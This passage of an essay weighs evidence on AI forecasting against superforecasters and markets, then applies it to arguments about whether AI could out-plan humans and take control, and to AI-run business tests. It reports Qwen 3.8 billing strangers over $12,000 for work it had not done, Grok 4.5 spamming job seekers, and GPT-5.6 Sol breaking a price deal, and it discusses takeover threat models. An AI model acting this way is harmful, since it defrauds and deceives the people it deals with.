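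Discussion would probably still help the superforecasters, though nobody has tested this. If it improved their pooled forecasts by about 10%, as it did for ordinary teams in the Good Judgment Project, their index on ForecastBench would rise from 68.9 to about 70.5, clearly above the best AI's 68.8. "AI equals superforecasters" therefore means that AI matches the median of superforecasters working separately, a high standard that people could probably exceed by working together.

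Another complaint is that the questions reward looking things up. Good Judgment points out that even some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, depend mostly on databases. The spring Metaculus contest slightly supports this, since the bots beat the professionals by 3.5 points on numerical questions but lost by 2.5 on yes/no questions and by 5 on multiple-choice ones. There were only 21 numerical and nine multiple-choice questions, so the pattern could easily be chance.

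de Neufville used to think that machines lacked the judgement to compete, and now gives judgement less weight. People often rely on it because a full analysis would take too long, while an AI can do in half an hour what would take de Neufville a week. For one question about an Ethiopian election, Preseen's system read results in Amharic from the election board's documents. If such research produces a better forecast, it hardly matters to the person using the forecast that no intuition was involved. It matters more for questions on which there is little to look up.

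### Matching humans and beating the market

For each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's price from ten days before the forecasts were due. A system could therefore get a good score by copying that price. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw.

Dominus calculated what pure copying would earn on market questions in August 2026:

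| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, these plain models were barely more accurate than forecasting 50% every time. With it, they did far better, but on average their own reasoning made their forecasts less accurate than the price itself.

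Dominus then tested 527 entries against the market's price on the day forecasts were due. Of these, 442 were significantly worse, and none was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. The test was slightly unfair because no entry had been given that price, and ten extra days of news had lowered the market's Brier score from 0.084 to 0.077. Still, three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying the price from ten days earlier.

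Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. Dominus thinks it is fair to accept these two p-values uncorrected, since other people had singled out both forecasters beforehand. That argument holds for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark since 2024, but it is less convincing for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled it out for doing well on this same leaderboard. The superforecasters' result also comes from only 57 questions, on which they scored 0.083 and the market 0.100.

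An AI system can match the best human forecasters without adding information to the market price, and there is little evidence that AI systems do add any. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. According to its explanations, the system had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment contrasts this with September 2025, when superforecasters kept their forecast of a rate cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but the squared error of a 100% forecast was only 0.0064 lower than that of a 92% market price, so it would take many such decisions to show a reliable advantage.

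The distinction matters less when no market exists, as with most questions a company or ministry wants answered. But a system that relies on market prices may do worse on these questions than its score suggests. The 51.5 shows how large the drop can be for a plain model with no search, though a system that does its own research should drop less.

### Tests on past events

Before 2026, most claims that AI equalled superforecasters came from backtests, in which a system predicts events that have already happened. Backtests are vulnerable to leakage, in which the answer reaches the system through its training data or a web page edited after the event. Telling a model to ignore the outcome doesn't solve this. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study in which models told to ignore an outcome had Brier scores that differed by 52% from those of models that had no access to it.

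Leaked answers could explain the AIA Forecaster's narrow lead over superforecasters in a backtest, where it scored 0.108 and their median scored 0.111 (lower is better). Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results, but the system reads many results per question, so the share of questions affected could be higher. If leaks gave away the answers to just 3% of the questions, they would account for the whole lead. In a later live test on 64 markets, the developers couldn't distinguish the system's accuracy from that of the market consensus.

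Leakage can't explain the recent results from Metaculus and ForecastBench, because the events hadn't happened when the systems answered.

### What kind of reasoning wins

Metaculus's prompt for its own bots is mostly a list of heuristics. The model must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. The prompt also includes the reminder that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". Bots with roughly this prompt finished in the top ten of every contest from 2024 to 2025, and one came first in early 2025.

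In the autumn 2025 survey, 40% of the top 15 winners said their bots explicitly calculated base rates, compared with 7% of the lower half of winners. A third of winners, but no non-winners, had their bots look up similar questions that had already closed. In two small experiments, prompts that told models to use Bayesian reasoning did worse than other prompts. The survey results are correlations among a few dozen bot makers, so some are probably due to chance. But the winning bots' methods resemble those of the best human forecasters, and the AI systems seem to win by applying the same rules more thoroughly.

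In spring 2026 Metaculus ran 65 bots that differed mainly in the underlying model, which gives some evidence on whether more reasoning improves forecasts. Each bot's score is relative to the others, and one point means about 1% more probability on the right answer.

| Model | Standard reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2 | 8.9 |

More reasoning seems to add two or three points, although the margins of error overlap. The older GPT-4.1, which has no built-in reasoning, scored 6.8 with a specially tuned prompt, about the same as the two newer models on their standard settings.

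Better research and pooling appear to help more than longer thinking. In autumn 2025, the five best bots with custom-built research programs beat a plain bot by 5 to 11 points per question. Picking the best five exaggerates the benefit, since some of them were lucky. But a forecaster who lacks a fact would plausibly gain more from finding it than from thinking longer without it.

The model a bot uses still matters. Plain bots improved by about 0.9 points a month as new models came out, and clever prompting never brought a weak model up to the level of the leading ones. The contests can't show whether newer models understand causes better or are just better at finding and weighing evidence.

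### What happens if

Decision makers often need a conditional forecast, the probability of an outcome if some other event or policy occurs. Alexander's example is how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. Several forecasting companies offer conditional forecasts, but around late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Its researchers told Alexander in November 2026 that the systems were probably still worse than top superforecasters and would improve gradually. A new test should give a better measurement in a few months. In the Freeciv experiments, models that learned a relevant fact usually moved their forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount, which may be part of the same weakness.

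Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone choosing a policy. Suppose the economy is bad in half of all election years. The opposition wins 80% of elections in bad years and 40% in good ones. A recession follows 50% of bad years and 10% of good years, whoever wins. The correct conditional forecasts are then:

| If this side wins | Chance of a recession |
|---|---|
| Opposition | 37% |
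| Government | 20% |

In this example, the opposition tends to win when the economy is already bad, so electing it appears to cause recessions even though the winner makes no difference.

A forecaster can fix this by estimating the chance separately for bad and good years. In bad years the chance is 50% whichever side wins, and in good years it is 10%. Ten such yes/no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team, though an AI could work through them with a lot of computing. Alexander reports that at least one company tries something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works.

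The method will be hard to study outside simulations, because nobody can rerun a real election. It also works only if the forecaster includes every condition that affects both the election and the economy. The forecaster needs a model of the causes to choose those conditions, so reasoning from first principles may matter more here than in ordinary forecasting contests.

### Will AI level off near the best humans?

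AI forecasters have improved rapidly over two years and are now about as accurate as humans. If the best human forecasters are already close to the limit set by irreducible uncertainty, gains in AI accuracy should now slow sharply.

The argument that forecasting has little room for improvement starts with a 2010 study by Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves, Duncan Watts and David Pennock, which *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses. They found that the typical error of prediction markets was only about 3% lower than that of simple statistical models for sport, and 6% lower for film revenues. Markets pool the knowledge of many motivated people, so if they hardly beat a simple formula, better reasoning may not improve forecasts much either. Reeves expects AI forecasting to level off at or slightly above the human level.

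The essay's author disagrees, and puts the chance that AI will far surpass top humans at about 70%. One objection is that the simple models already included the most important facts. The film model used the number of screens that would show each film and how often people had searched for it on Google, which is enough to tell a blockbuster from an obscure independent film. A 6% gain over that model could reflect a lot of insight.

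The other objection is that sports leagues try to make results unpredictable, for instance with salary caps that keep teams evenly matched. Goel and colleagues anticipated this and looked separately at American football games between a winning team and a losing one:

| Method | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| Home advantage only | 15.1 |
| Home advantage and both teams' records | 13.5 |
| Best prediction market | 13.0 |

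The market's lead over the better formula was still under 4%, so close matches alone don't explain the result. But these games took place under rules designed to keep the league competitive, and geopolitics has no such rules. That may be why forecasters beat a 50% guess by so much more in geopolitics than in sport.

Estimates of how much better AI could get at forecasting are guesses. The essay makes three by analogy, on a scale where professional forecasters score about 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. AI would reach 56 if it improves on top humans by as much as markets improved on simple models, and 65 if it improves on top humans by as much as Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team, improved on ordinary professionals. It would reach 85 if the remaining gap is like the one between chess champions and the best chess programs.

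The essay converts these scores into forecasts on questions where a good market gives a probability of 50%. For events that go on to happen, the AI's forecasts would average 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the analogy. If its forecasts are calibrated, those figures correspond to Brier scores of 0.23, 0.22 and 0.19, compared with the market's 0.25. Most of the error remains even under the most optimistic analogy. The chess comparison is the weakest of the three, because a chess program has full information about the board and can practise against itself millions of times.

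The room for better reasoning to improve forecasts probably varies a lot between subjects. A football match depends on bounces and injuries that nobody can foresee. Whether AI will take most jobs by 2050 is a better place to look for improvement than next month's share prices. The essay suggests that this question may be quite predictable to someone who really understood both AI and economics, but that seems too optimistic, since the answer also depends on 25 years of laws and elections and on how people react to the forecasts.

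Further Metaculus contests could show which view is right if the difference is large. If a point on the essay's scale roughly equals a head-to-head point, an AI that reached 56 would lead the professionals by about 21 points. The professionals' own lead was that large in the second quarter of 2025, and it was unmistakable after 93 questions. If scores vary as much as they did last summer, distinguishing a 3-point lead from a tie would take more than four times as many questions as Metaculus asked.

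## What the evidence implies for claims about AI in policy and strategy

Some people who fear that AI could take control from humanity expect it to do so by making better long-term plans than governments and companies can. If forecasting has a ceiling and the best humans are already near it, its plans might not be much better than human ones. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (Barak and Edelman, 2022) sets out this argument in detail.

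### Barak and Edelman's argument

Barak and Edelman divide goals by how soon someone can judge the result. Engineers can test a bridge design before anyone builds the bridge, so designing one is a short-term goal. Nobody can judge a company's ten-year strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out, so that is a long-term goal. The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. A long-term strategy depends on predicting the distant effects of today's actions, in a world full of people who are hard to predict.
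2. Errors grow with the horizon until even the best forecaster does no better than a simple heuristic.
3. Beyond that horizon, more intelligence adds little.
4. People can use short-term AI for engineering, programming and analysis, so they can plan about as well as an AI could.
5. An AI that sets its own long-term strategy therefore has no decisive advantage over people with such tools.

They illustrate the second and third steps with a curve they call a cartoon. As the horizon lengthens, the outcome gets more uncertain, and a near-optimal forecast takes more skill. Eventually the system becomes unpredictable, and the best remaining forecast is a simple heuristic that takes limited skill.

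Suppose, for illustration, that one forecaster beats the base rate by 0.08 on the Brier score for events next week, a much better one beats it by 0.16, and both leads halve with every three months further ahead they forecast. For events a year away, the leads are about 0.005 and 0.010. The better forecaster is still twice as far ahead of the base rate, but the gap between the forecasters has shrunk from 0.08 to 0.005.

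Barak and Edelman compare two ways to use AI in running a company. An AI advisor recommends decisions and explains them in terms people can check, such as selling at a loss to gain market share. An AI chief executive follows a strategy that may have no short explanation, like a chess program that gives up its queen after calculating millions of variations. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies work in the real world, and doubt that a company's board would follow one blindly.

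They also doubt that developers could easily train such a strategist by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from rewards. If each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, only 0.5% of 50-step attempts reach the reward, so the system rarely gets a reward to learn from. As of 2022, this method had seen little success outside games. Developers have since used it to train models that write software for hours, which weakens the objection for work that a computer can check along the way, but not for a ten-year strategy, which nobody can rerun thousands of times.

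The evidence from forecasting tournaments fits the general shape of the curve. But the curve has no scale, and the limit on how far ahead people can forecast depends on the forecaster and the subject. Superforecasters could forecast further ahead than other people, and forecasts about nuclear weapons lost accuracy more slowly than forecasts about borders.

Heninger, replying for AI Impacts, objects that using heuristics well can take a lot of skill. Heninger thinks extra intelligence helps less in a chaotic system, but the best forecast may still take just as much skill. For instance, forecasters of AI progress needed some understanding to apply "assume little will change" to the growth rate instead of the level.

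### What Swedish army tests show about executives

For evidence that long-term decisions reward intelligence less, Barak and Edelman turn to a study of Swedish men by Dal Bó and colleagues. It compares the cognitive scores they got in army entrance tests with their later occupations:

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
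| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |

Heads of the largest companies scored lower than doctors but earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean.

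The test couldn't have shown that, because its scores run only from 1 to 9, and 9 is two standard deviations above the mean. The average of 6.7 still shows that most of these executives were well below the top score.

Heninger suggests another explanation, that executives also need skills such as charisma, and that there may be a trade-off between these and intelligence. Even without a trade-off, people chosen for several qualities will average lower on each than people chosen for that quality alone. Suppose boards choose the best 0.1% of people on the sum of 16 unrelated and equally important traits, one of which is intelligence. The chosen executives would average only 0.84 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, almost exactly the figure for large companies, even though each extra point of intelligence would help them as much as a point of any other trait.

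This example partly supports Barak and Edelman, because intelligence is only one of 16 things that matter in it. But it also shows that more intelligence, especially far above the human range, could still help even if the average score is modest. In the table, chief executives of bigger companies have higher scores, which fits Barak and Edelman's theory poorly because bigger companies presumably require decisions with longer horizons and more people involved. But bigger companies also pay more, so they may attract more able candidates.

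### Planning without long-range forecasts

Heninger accepts that intelligence has diminishing returns in chaotic systems, but doubts that people with limited AI tools could compete with a superintelligent AI. People are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems. On this view, Barak and Edelman have shown that the gap between such people and a superintelligent AI is smaller than one might expect, but not that it is close to zero.

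A strategist also may not need long-range forecasts. One LessWrong reader of Barak and Edelman's essay pointed out that an AI with no advantage in long-term planning would choose short, simple plans in areas where it did have an advantage, such as breaking into computer networks. Barak and Edelman count hacking as a short-term skill, so people could use the same kind of AI to defend themselves, for instance by proving mathematically that important software is secure. Whether attackers or defenders would gain more depends on the software, which forecasting scores don't measure.

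Vanessa Kosoy, another reader, argued that the essay misapplies chaos theory. A chaotic system loses all trace of its starting point if it stays within a limited range of states. But wealth and technology have kept growing for a long time without settling into such a range. Barak replied that growth is the predictable part of the future, that a fairly simple baseline captures it best, and that the rest is noise.

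Barak may be right about forecasting growth, but an actor can benefit from growth without forecasting it in detail. A company that grows by 10% a year will be twice as large after 25 years as one that started at the same size and grows by 7%, even if neither can predict any particular year. If AI produces better technology or makes workers more productive, its owner gets this advantage. An AI system acting for itself could get it too, if it controlled enough resources.

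Strategists can also adapt as events unfold, so they don't always need to predict far ahead. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) makes a similar point about surprises, drawing on Tetlock and Gardner. Forecasters might not have foreseen the attacks of 11 September 2001, but after the attacks it was much easier to predict whether the United States would threaten the Taliban. An AI that works out such consequences before its rivals do could benefit from an event it didn't predict.

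The same paper describes a professor who predicted how Poland's economy would respond to the change from socialism to a market economy. The professor's model had only three causal factors: inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. Its predictions were fairly accurate, but unemployment rose more slowly than expected because the government was reluctant to close unproductive factories. A forecaster could add this reluctance to the model and do better next time.

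People can apparently keep only about three causal factors in mind when they imagine how events will unfold, and the paper suggests that an AI could use far more. That might help a great deal in a field with plenty of feedback, but a model with that many factors could easily overfit when there are few past cases.

The claim that people with AI tools can keep up is harder to assess. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that a person working with a chess program used to beat chess programs alone, but that the person later became unnecessary. Business and politics may be different because winning there depends on other people's cooperation. Another LessWrong reader thought that a group led by humans would win others' trust more easily, which might outweigh a modest disadvantage in planning.

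### How small edges add up

A small advantage can matter a lot if an actor can use it many times. Suppose an AI has a 55% chance of winning each of 101 independent contests, and the side that wins the most contests wins overall. The AI wins 55.6 contests on average, with a standard deviation of 5.0. It needs 51 to win overall, so it loses only if its total is about one standard deviation or more below average, and it wins overall about 84% of the time.

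This depends heavily on how the contests fit together:

| Situation, with a 55% chance in each contest | Chance of overall success |
|---|---|
| One contest | 55% |
| 101 independent contests of equal weight | 84% |
| 1,001 independent contests of equal weight | 99.9% |
| 101 contests, one of which counts as much as 21 others | 61% |
| 101 contests that depend on shared conditions | 58% |
| A plan that fails unless all ten steps succeed | 0.25% |

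In the row with shared conditions, the AI has a 65% chance of winning each contest if conditions suit it and a 45% chance if they don't, and the two cases are equally likely. Its average chance is still 55%, but bad conditions lower its chance in every contest at once, so its losses no longer average out.

Real strategic decisions often depend on each other in this way. A government at war makes hundreds of choices about troops, sanctions and negotiations, but many of them rest on one judgement about how long the enemy will hold out. If that judgement is wrong, most of the choices are wrong too. A few decisions, such as whether to start the war, also matter far more than the rest. If an opponent notices what gives the AI its edge, the 55% may not last.

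A small advantage is most dangerous in activities with many separate attempts, such as trading shares, sending fraudulent messages or looking for flaws in software. Libratus needed only a modest advantage per poker hand to win clearly over 120,000 hands. A small advantage is much less useful in an elaborate plan where every step has to work. Here Barak and Edelman's scepticism seems right, unless the AI can repair the plan after a step fails.

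### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more testable claim in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think AI can far surpass people in relatively few real-world thinking tasks, because in many others much of the error is irreducible and people already perform close to the limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

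The prediction has held so far, though the evidence has shifted in AI's favor. By summer 2026, the best AI systems roughly matched the professional forecasters on Metaculus and the superforecasters on ForecastBench. These results are consistent with AI leveling off at the human limit or being about to pass it.

If AI takes a small lead, that lead will be hard to interpret. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. If an AI beats a human team only because the team is slightly overconfident, they could say that a simple correction would have closed the gap. The human team in their comparison is also stronger than the human side in most contests, since ForecastBench's superforecasters mostly worked alone. And if the team's "simple automated tools" include a leading AI forecaster, the team can always copy the AI's answer.

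The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that some error is surely irreducible, but that there is no reason to expect the limit to be at the human level. The group, which expects AI to advance very quickly, points out that people differ in forecasting skill. Someone looking for the limit might have chosen professional pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010, and teams of superforecasters without special tools in 2020. There is also no particular reason why evolution would have given people the best possible Brier scores.

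This history is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know the limit. But it can't show how much room for improvement is left, because people can keep breaking a record by smaller and smaller margins. The AI Futures Project concedes that the remaining room in forecasting may not be large, and that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well. The larger disagreement is about whether AI will soon start to improve itself very rapidly. An AI that did so could gain power through technology even if its election forecasts were barely better than a superforecaster's.

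Narayanan and Kapoor also concede a difficulty with the idea of humans with AI advisors. They expect that if a person has to approve every decision an AI makes, in most cases either the person will start approving decisions without properly checking them or the organisation will lose to a less careful competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic shutdowns, which let people keep control without slowing down every decision.

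### AI systems that run businesses

Researchers have begun to test AI systems as managers, mostly in simulations. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had models run a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. Each model started with $1 million and no customers, and was scored on the cash it had left at the end. It set prices, bought advertising, paid for research and negotiated with business customers. It had to work out from sales records and social media what 26 groups of customers wanted, while competitors kept raising those customers' expectations.

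Sixteen models each had three attempts, and these are the best results:

| Manager | Final cash, best attempt | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | $15.8 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| The other 13 models | under $0.4 million | 21 of 39 |

The simple rule kept prices fixed, concentrated on a few customer groups and adjusted its computer capacity to recent use. It beat every model, but the comparison was somewhat unfair because Chen and colleagues tried many variants of the rule in the simulation and reported the best one, while the models had to learn about the market as they went. When the study first came out, The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reported that the rule beat nearly all the models, so its lead over the strongest ones may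 depend on the version of the study.

The result doesn't show that heuristics are as good as anything at long horizons. Chen and colleagues estimate very roughly that a company could end with up to $2.2 billion, and the rule earned less than 1% of that. The attainable limit is probably much lower, because the estimate includes revenue from every group of customers at the highest prices they would support, which no manager could know at the start. Even so, it seems a better strategist could have earned much more than the rule did.

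When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days, every model they tested still finished with less money than it started with. This suggests that the long horizon wasn't the only difficulty, though 50 days may be too short to recover the cost of setting up a company. The stronger models predicted their own cash four weeks ahead more accurately and made more contingency plans, which suggests that foresight helps a manager at that range.

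Results from other simulations are also mixed. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) put eleven models in charge of a company's finances for 132 simulated months. Only 16% of attempts survived to the end, and larger models weren't reliably better. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models run a simulated vending machine business for a year. As of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times as much.

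Some tests have AI models compete with each other. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six AI agents ran the farms, roasters and shops in a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra. In another Andon Labs test, three models ran competing vending machines and could email each other. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. These results show which models do well against other models, but people might respond quite differently to the same tactics.

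AI models have done badly at running real businesses. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven models each got $300, a computer, and instructions to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had any revenue. Qwen 3.8 had billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, and Grok 4.5 had collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam.

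Andon Labs ran a more careful test, starting on 30 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. The models weren't allowed to contact strangers to sell things. All 15 businesses lost money. Astra did best, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists the individual businesses, including one selling funeral programmes that made two sales and lost $503.

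A model that did nothing would have won this contest, so "no change" was again a hard baseline to beat. But few human founders make a profit in their first 77 hours either. The test shows that current models can't reliably make quick money from nothing, but it shows very little about their long-term strategy. AI-run businesses can last longer than this three-day test. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Andon Labs went from one machine in an office to AI-run shops and cafes within a year, although expansion doesn't prove that the businesses are profitable.

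None of these tests makes the comparison Barak and Edelman propose, between a company with a human chief executive and AI advisors and one run entirely by AI. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026), which tested models on decisions about moving a company's resources, lists a comparison with business students or executives as future work. Today's models often manage a company badly, but better models clearly do better in several of the simulations, so these failures are weak evidence about how well AI could eventually manage one. They do show that forecasting about as well as superforecasters isn't enough to make an AI a good manager.

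### From forecasts to policy advice

Governments that want policy advice from AI need more than accurate forecasts of events. Suppose a foreign ministry wants to know whether peacekeepers help ceasefires last, and the record of 100 past ceasefires (with invented numbers) looks like this:

| Type of ceasefire | War resumed, with peacekeepers | War resumed, without peacekeepers |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 16 of 40 (40%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
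| Stable | 1 of 10 (10%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| **All** | **17 of 50 (34%)** | **14 of 50 (28%)** |

War resumed more often after ceasefires with peacekeepers than after those without. A forecaster who knows only whether a ceasefire has peacekeepers should therefore predict a higher risk when it does, and these forecasts would be well calibrated. But among fragile ceasefires, war resumed less often when there were peacekeepers, and the same was true among stable ones. Peacekeepers look harmful overall because fragility makes war more likely and also makes the United Nations more likely to send them.

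If the ministry mistook the forecast for policy advice, it might argue for withdrawing peacekeepers everywhere. If the peacekeepers cause the difference within each type, withdrawing them all would mean that war resumes in 40 of 100 such ceasefires instead of 31, while sending them to all 100 would reduce the number to 25.

More data of the same kind wouldn't solve this problem. A million ceasefires could produce the same 34% and 28%, only with smaller margins of error. As in the example of elections and recessions, the analyst has to know which conditions matter and be able to measure them. An AI might be good at suggesting what to measure, since it can read far more about each ceasefire than a human analyst can. But its score on event forecasts wouldn't show whether it had found all the common causes.

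Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to learn slowly about subjects like economic policy, because learning may require experiments on people, which societies limit for good reasons. The AI Futures Project replies that some people become very good at social science mostly by reading history and dealing with others, and that an AI could learn from the hundreds of millions of conversations people have with ChatGPT every day. Those conversations could reveal a lot about what people want and how they respond to advice, but they are less likely to show what would have happened to a country under a different policy.

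Policy advice is also harder to score than a forecast. If the ministry sends peacekeepers and the truce holds, nobody can observe whether it would have held without them. Experiments get around this by comparing similar groups. GPT-4 was already fairly good at predicting which treatments work best in survey experiments. A tax office can ask an AI which of two reminder letters will work better, send each to a random half of late payers, and see whether the AI was right. A government deciding whether to leave a currency union can't test the advice that way.
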